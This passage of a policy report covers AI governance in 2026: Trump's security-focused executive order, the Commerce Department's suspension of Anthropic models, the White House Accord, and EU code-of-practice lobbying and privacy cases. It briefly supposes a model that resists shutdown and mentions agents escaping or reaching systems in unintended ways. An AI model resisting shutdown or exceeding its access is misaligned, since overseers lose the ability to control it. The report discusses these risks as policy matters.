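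Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, and technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. That morning he postponed the signing indefinitely. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had telephoned him to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but he now argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft.

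The next day the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the figures, and voters who support the rules in a poll may not care much about AI at an election. Trump had to weigh the poll against calls from people he knew well.

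Wiles revived the order with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling officials that their models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. WIRED's sources say that Trump approved a 30-day version on the evening of 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry supported it. None of them credits the Humans First letter. It may have made Wiles's job easier by showing that part of Trump's base wanted action, but its main demand was not met.

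### What Trump signed

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409, White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Several news reports described this as 30 days before public release, which is a different and probably later date.

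The order offers little to campaigners worried about dangers other than hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted shutdown, would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, which Biden's order focused on, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

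In section 3(c) Trump addressed the fear Sacks had raised. Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This wording stops officials from treating the order as authority for a licensing system, but it does not cancel powers they have from other sources. A later clause expressly preserves the authority the law already gives to departments.

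The framework remained confidential. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish it (letter available from ARI, 2026). They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. These groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they agreed that the public should know how the government reviews models. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and encourage regulatory capture.

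### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled all access to both that night. Officials worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit the help Fable 5 can give hackers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July.

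The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act. That law lets the department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chip technology to China, but never one as broad as this order, which covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

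Export controls do not cover sales to Americans, but the June order cut off Americans too, presumably because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality overnight. Any developer with customers around the world would face the same difficulty. Campaigners who want the government to have the power to halt a dangerous release might conclude that it already does.

Campaigners should be careful about relying on the order as a precedent. Anthropic complied instead of suing, so no court has decided whether the law allows such a broad order. The order also applied only to access, so Anthropic could have kept training its next model. Because the Commerce Department acted through a private letter, it set no public standard that campaigners could ask it to apply to the next company. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated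 a supply chain risk in February. The published accounts attribute the order to officials' security concerns and do not mention a campaign.

### Letters after the Hugging Face break-in

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies made the next appeal to Washington in a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research could speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together.

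Employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a sympathetic commentary, explains that they wanted the tools for future use and did not ask anyone to change pace now. People could therefore sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, makes the request sound more immediate than it was. According to ČT24's *Zpomalte vývoj AI, volají zaměstnanci předních technologických firem*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also backed the statement.

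OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, which was easy for them because the employees had asked for research and diplomacy, and neither would oblige the companies to do anything yet. But the letter made it harder for a president to dismiss loss of control as the worry of people who don't understand the technology. ControlAI had to recruit British politicians one meeting at a time to gain similar credibility.

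A letter dated 30 July, also available from ARI (2026), came much closer to demanding binding rules. The signatories wanted a thorough investigation of the break-in, with independent auditors. They then wanted Trump to build on his June order with "clear rules requiring transparency" about companies' internal capabilities, testing and incidents. They also asked for meaningful evaluation before deployment and oversight of the release of models that pose serious risks. Trump could have met the transparency demand, at least in part, by using the Defense Production Act as Biden had, but two months later he chose a voluntary agreement.

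### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. Both report to an independent board committee.

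The break-in at Hugging Face evidently influenced the text, since it addresses models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. The outside auditor also resembles something requested in the July letter. But a company under the Accord hires its own auditor, and the text doesn't specify how the auditor should test a model.

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This could be a nuisance for groups that want to ban superintelligence, because voters who hear officials use the term for an ordinary chatbot may reasonably wonder why anyone would want to ban it.

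A White House task force oversees the next steps. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last subject gives campaigners worried about loss of control an official process to contribute to, which the June order did not.

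On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the first dates. CNA (2026) gives them as follows.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
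| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which Semafor still called nonbinding. The deadlines help satisfy one part of the four-part test for a binding measure, because anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the companies will write their own minimum standards, so a firm could meet every deadline with very weak controls.

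The Accord fails the other three parts. It has no basis in statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026), and it leaves the policing to the companies. The task force can call executives to a meeting, but the Accord gives it no power to demand an auditor's report or stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission might act if a company lied to customers about having been audited, but only over the lie, which the company could avoid by openly leaving the Accord.

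The Accord may still change what companies do. An auditor may find real problems, and a director who has read the report will find it harder to plead ignorance. Campaigners can also check in January whether each company has kept its commitments and publicise any failure, which they cannot do with a developer that never signed.

### Why the administration prefers voluntary commitments

Trump's main argument is competition with China. When he postponed the May draft, he told reporters that the United States was leading and that he did not want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that". In the June order he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". His officials also say they can improve security faster by working with companies than by giving them orders.

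The argument has some force against a long compulsory review. A company that had to wait 90 days before every release could lose much of its lead over a Chinese competitor that did not have to wait. The argument is much weaker against a legal duty to hire an auditor or report an escaped agent. The six companies have already promised to hire auditors, so a law requiring them to do so would add little to their costs if they mean to keep the promise, and it would also apply to competitors that have promised nothing.

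Wiles rebuked Hassett on the grounds that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Licensing would let officials decide which companies could sell models and when, but the government had already made that kind of decision about Mythos, and a month later it did so again with Fable 5. In May it was not giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same scrutiny, although tests by OpenAI and AISI had found that model almost as capable as Mythos. A published rule that applied to every developer above a threshold would leave officials less room for favouritism than private orders to one company do.

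Sacks objected that voluntary vetting would make later regulation easier, and he may be right. The next president will inherit a classified test for dangerous models, and perhaps experienced auditors and several companies used to government review. If Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, that president could require reports from developers without a new statute, as Biden did in 2023.

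## Lobbying the European Commission while it writes the detailed rules

In the AI Act, the European Parliament and the member governments gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, explicit power over general-purpose models, so campaigners in Brussels do not need to find an old statute that might cover AI. Because the Act only outlines developers' duties, the lobbying continued after the vote and moved on to details such as which dangers a company must test for and how hard it must try to prevent them.

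### What the Act settles and what it leaves open

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, attack it in tests, report incidents and protect it from hackers, according to the European Commission's *Background Consultation Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024). The Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

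A code of practice supplies this detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show how its other measures achieve the same thing, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* explains. European technical standards will eventually take over this role, though they are not expected before August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

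The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model and require the provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, have it taken off the European market, or fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025 have a two-year grace period, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

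The Act therefore passes most of the four-part test for a binding measure, but whether it imposes a definite duty depends heavily on the code. Anyone can tell whether a company reported an incident, but whether it evaluated a model properly is a matter of degree. Officials will probably judge companies against the code, even those that have not signed it.

These powers have gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, so the Act may not cover an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption about agents that plan and adapt as they work.

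Campaign groups have no formal right to start a case against a model's provider. A business that builds on the model can file a complaint, and an independent scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert. A campaign group might do best to take its evidence to such a business or to the panel.

### Who took part in drafting the code

The AI Office invited applications in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. The office chose thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament (MEP). Participants could comment at meetings or in writing. They had until 28 November to respond to the first draft, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The experts published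 further drafts on 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also had private workshops with the experts in each round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling these companies the code's "main addressees". Before the first workshop, the Commission promised to share high-level minutes with everyone taking part (the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024)).

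Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said the promised minutes never reached them.

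These organisations had to submit their questions in advance through an online platform, where other participants could vote on the questions. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, and sometimes they had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The head of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

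The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had used the same channels, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the private workshops. Google had complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but an organisation that could only vote on questions had much less influence than one that could talk to the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

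### How the text changed

Two provisions show what happened between drafts, one on models that cause large-scale illegal discrimination and the other on copyright in training data that a developer obtains from someone else.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright in other people's datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | Companies must carry out "copyright due diligence" |
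| Second draft, December 2024 | Still mandatory, but a new optional list appears for other risks | Due diligence remains |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional list | Companies must "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that companies must always assess, though they must consider fundamental rights when looking for others | No equivalent measure |

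Google and Microsoft had asked for checks for discrimination to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they did so in identical words. The third draft made the checks optional unless a company judged the risk to be both reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The lobbying papers do not prove that the experts changed the text because of the two companies, but the coordinated request and the timing make it likely that the companies had some effect.

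The copyright changes made enforcement harder too. A regulator can ask for evidence that a company carried out due diligence, but it would find it much harder to prove that the company's efforts were unreasonable. Similarly, the third draft replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final version was firmer, requiring companies to adopt proportionate technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

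Civil society groups protested the third draft in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, and eight current and former MEPs told her of their "great concern". Fortune (2025) reported that some lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission was weakening it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. These protests may have led to the final code's requirement to consider fundamental rights, but each company still decides whether a risk to those rights is systemic.

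Campaigners worried about loss of control did better, since it is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the first draft had listed the automated use of AI for research and development as a separate systemic risk, according to Akin's *EU AI Act in Action*. In the final code it is only one of many capabilities that a company should take into account when looking for risks. The difference became more important in 2026, when AISI's directors warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models.

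### Why the companies had so much leverage

Because the code was voluntary, companies had leverage over its contents: they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the companies did not sign, the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code, and Trump had already threatened tariffs over European fines on technology companies.

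The Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the code was inadequate or late, so it could have told the companies that they would face binding rules if they refused the voluntary code. But this threat would have meant a much more open quarrel with Washington, and Virkkunen had promised in February that the code would not create "any extra burden".

Campaigners had no comparable threat. Their leaving would do the Commission little harm, since the Act did not require any campaign group to agree to the code. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, while other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them. Their presence allowed the Commission to say that civil society had taken part. As the work neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given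 a few leading American companies privileged access.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Virkkunen said AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs" (AI, Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, thought the providers had won important concessions (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

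Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

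European campaigners got a weaker code than the first draft, but the Act still binds companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. This is a large advantage over the White House Accord, which a company can leave without breaking any law.

### Complaints about the process

Campaigners who lost arguments over the text could still complain to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission had reached it. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She can ask difficult questions and make recommendations, but she cannot order the Commission to change a rule.

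In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that one of them, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year drafting began. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings, but also summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he considered them politically problematic.

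An MEP complained about the content of the code. The Act requires providers to keep information on how much energy their models use, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). If the Commission is right about its powers, campaigners have to get the clauses they want during drafting.

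The EU Ombudsman has also looked into the Commission's appointment of Mr Snabe as AI envoy. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who says Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

### The standards committee

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, also need detail, and the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. Once the Commission has approved one of their standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The two bodies must therefore decide questions that look technical but involve people's rights, such as how much bias a hiring system may have.

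CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to belong to it.

| Who they represented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38 per cent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 per cent |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16 per cent |
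| Civil society | 13 | 9 per cent |
| Others | 29 | 20 per cent |

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. In its reply to an Ombudsman inquiry into the standards, the Commission also cites a different figure, from a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The count and the questionnaire could both be right, because the questionnaire grouped campaigners with officials and professors. The Commission did not give civil society's own share, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

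Large companies also have a greater advantage than membership figures show. The national standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join one in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then learning that they all had the same manager. The European trade union confederation and the consumer, environmental and small-business organisations receive EU money to take part, but cannot vote.

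The Commission argued that the work needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the standards. Companies know things about their products that nobody else does, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to keep the names of the experts' employers secret. The Commission also argued that the public has no overriding interest in seeing the minutes because draft standards are not yet law. But the experts will have made most of the important choices by the time the standards become law.

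Campaigners and independent experts have still won arguments there. Large American companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management. The standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Critics on the committee objected, and the Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some participants suspected that the companies wanted the delay.

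### The Digital Omnibus

The late standards helped companies get the law itself delayed. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered data protection. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards to follow.

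LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the positions of the large American companies. Five of them spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Such a comparison can show that companies got what they asked for, but it is less useful for deciding whose lobbying mattered, because European manufacturers and some national governments also wanted a delay.

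Days before the Commission published the package, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions urged it not to reopen the EU's digital laws. The Commission went ahead, and the AI part of the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

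The groups did better on some of the details. The Commission had proposed letting companies skip registering a system in a public database if they had themselves judged it exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the member governments restored the registration requirement. Without it, outsiders would have had little chance of spotting a company that had wrongly exempted itself.

Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale. The harm was obvious and the victims were easy to identify, so lawmakers were able to add a ban even to a law meant to lighten the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement.

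The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, although the companies' letter had asked for a pause there too. Campaigners concerned with frontier models again lost less than those concerned with discrimination. The sixteen-month delay gives companies time to ask for another one. It also means that a person whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job before December 2027 will have to rely on older equality and data protection laws.

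## Using regulators and planning authorities that already have powers

A campaign can avoid a fight over new rules by asking an authority to use the powers it already has. Privacy regulators in Europe and Brazil have used existing rules to interrupt the training of AI models, and American towns have used their planning powers to limit data centres. Nobody designed these powers to deal with dangerous models, though, and an agency that doesn't want to act can often decline.

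### How a privacy complaint can stop training

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. Training a model on people's posts counts as processing. AI companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use the data without asking permission if they need it for a legitimate purpose that people's rights do not outweigh. Privacy groups want them to ask for consent instead. Few users would opt in, so the choice of ground largely determines how much data a company gets.

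Anyone whose data a company uses can complain to a national data protection authority, and a non-profit can complain on their behalf. Campaign groups have no such right under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The data protection authority can ban the processing and fine the company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on both. In an urgent case, an authority elsewhere can order the company to stop the processing in that authority's own country for up to three months. It can also ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for a decision that applies across the EU.

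These powers meet all four parts of the test for a binding measure, which is unusual for an existing law that covers training. Three cases that began in 2024 had very different results.

| Case | Who began it | What was binding | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in the EU | The regulator and campaigners, separately | Nothing, because Meta chose to pause | Just over eleven months |
| Meta in Brazil | The regulator | An order backed by a daily fine | Just over eight weeks, but longer for children's data |
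| X in the EU | Consumer groups complained, then the regulator went to court | An undertaking to the court | Permanent, but only for data from a twelve-week period |

### Meta's pause in Europe

Meta planned to start training its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram content on 26 June 2024. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries and asked for the urgency procedure. noyb (2024) objected that Meta was making some 400 million users fill in a form and give reasons if they wanted to keep their data out. It also claimed that the plan covered non-public data going back to 2007. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) describes the plan much more narrowly, as covering public content shared by adults.

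Meta paused its plan eight days after the complaints. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), published by the Data Protection Commission (DPC), attributes the pause to the regulator's "intensive engagement" with Meta, which had told the DPC about its plans in March. Meta also told its users that it was postponing because of feedback from regulators. noyb had accused the DPC of letting the plan through under a "deal", and a German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had sent Meta a formal warning. The campaigners probably added to the pressure, since Meta paused less than two weeks before the planned start date, but the regulator already had concerns.

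No one had ordered Meta to stop, so it could resume without getting an order lifted. During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, and in December 2024 the Board set out general criteria for judging such cases. Meta then submitted a revised plan, and the DPC obtained several changes. Users got longer notice and an easier objection form, and Meta agreed to filter the data and remove some identifying details. Training was to begin on 27 May 2025, and Meta had to report to the DPC that October on how well these safeguards worked.

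Campaigners tried to prevent the restart. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and raised the possibility of an injunction or a class action. On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused on 23 May. The judges found, on the quick review that urgent proceedings allow, that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

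The consumer group's second argument was that Meta would breach the EU's Digital Markets Act by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The Act forbids the largest platforms from combining a user's personal data from different services without consent. The judges rejected the argument because they read "combining" as deliberately linking data about the same person, as in a user profile, and Meta was adding partly de-identified fragments to an unstructured collection. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree, and that they could not refer the question to the European Court of Justice in an urgent case. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), the ruling is final.

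noyb's complaints did not produce a ban either. Its noyb case log for one of them records a decision by the DPC on 16 March 2026, 21 months after the group filed it, and marks the case "Lost".

The legal dispute was partly about whether Meta needed the data. Meta told the Cologne court that it had no equally suitable alternative, particularly for teaching its AI about regional customs. noyb reports that Schrems called this laughable because other companies had built better models without data from social networks. If he is right, Meta's legal case is weaker than the judges thought, but a ban on using the data would also do very little to slow the development of powerful models. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, while it was barred from using personal data for training in Brazil and had paused its plans in Europe.

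### Brazil's order and the case against X

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, moved faster than the Irish regulator. It opened an inspection of Meta on its own initiative and on 2 July 2024 issued a binding order to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data immediately. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Public posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interest as a ground for using such sensitive data. People who had posted for family and friends, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on those posts. Meta had notified Europeans of the change by email and in its apps, but not Brazilians, who had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

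Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator upheld the suspension because Meta had promised improvements without showing that they were in place or giving a date for them. It gave the company five more working days to submit a plan. On 30 August it accepted the plan and lifted the suspension for everyone except under-18s. The plan included 30 days' notice to users and a simpler way to opt out. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decision left unclear what would happen to any data Meta had already used.

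The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. Meta's revenue in 2023 was roughly $370 million a day, so the fine alone can hardly explain why it cooperated. It had more to lose from a long dispute with the regulator of one of its largest markets. In December the ANPD also banned X from training AI on children's data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024).

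Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was much tougher on X than it had been on Meta. X had been using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, since 7 May 2024. After consumer organisations complained (Pinsent Masons, 2024), the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order under a power it had not used before. X called the request unwarranted and said the regulator was singling it out. But the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) announced that X had agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of the posts it had processed up to 1 August. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court closed the case, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

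A company that breaks an undertaking to a court can be in contempt, so X's promise had a legal force that Meta's pause lacked. But the promise covered only data from a twelve-week period, and X did not have to delete models it had already trained on that data, as RPC's *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* explains. This is a serious gap for someone worried about a model's abilities, because the model keeps whatever it learned from the posts even after the company has deleted its copies of them.

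Privacy law may soon be less useful to European campaigners. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member governments agreed on a position on the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus. According to noyb, the text would treat the use of personal data "in the context of AI" as generally lawful, on the assumption that companies have an overriding legitimate interest. noyb opposes the change, calling it "digital expropriation", and the text does still refer to people's existing right to object in specific cases. The governments still had to agree on the text with the European Parliament before it could become law. If it passes in that form, a group in noyb's position would lose its main argument.

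### A petition the agency could refuse

In the United States, anyone can petition a federal agency to make a rule. The agency has to respond, but it has wide discretion to refuse. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, and the FEC declined to make one. That petition concerned the use of AI rather than its development, but an agency could also refuse a petition for a rule on model testing.

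American law already forbids a candidate to fraudulently claim to speak or act for an opponent in a damaging way. Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule stating that this ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign material, unless the material clearly discloses that AI made the content and that the events are not real. The FEC's six members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, split three to three on the first petition. Public Citizen complained that they had refused even to accept comments. It submitted a second petition on 13 July 2023, and the FEC invited comments and received more than 2,000.

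On 19 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) rejected the petition for a new rulemaking. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) says it did so because the statute is "technology neutral". The statute already applies to fraud by any means, including AI, so the FEC would decide each case as it arose. AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* reports that the vote was three to one, with two abstentions. The commissioners then voted five to one to adopt an interpretive rule that took much the same position on the statute.

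An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out that the FEC's rule does not settle whether a fake video of a candidate counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, which is what Public Citizen had asked. The FEC reasonably argued that a law against fraud doesn't need a new version for every technology, but its rule left campaigns in October 2024 no better informed than before the petition about whether they could lawfully run a particular deepfake.

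If an agency refuses a group's petition, the group can sue, though courts rarely overturn these refusals. The best-known exception began in 1999, when the International Center for Technology Assessment and other groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the agency's reasons had too little to do with the statute. That ruling came eight years after the petition, even though the petitioners could rely on a broadly worded air pollution law. A group asking for a rule on frontier models would have trouble finding a statute as suitable, and may think eight years is too long to wait.

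### Local limits on data centres

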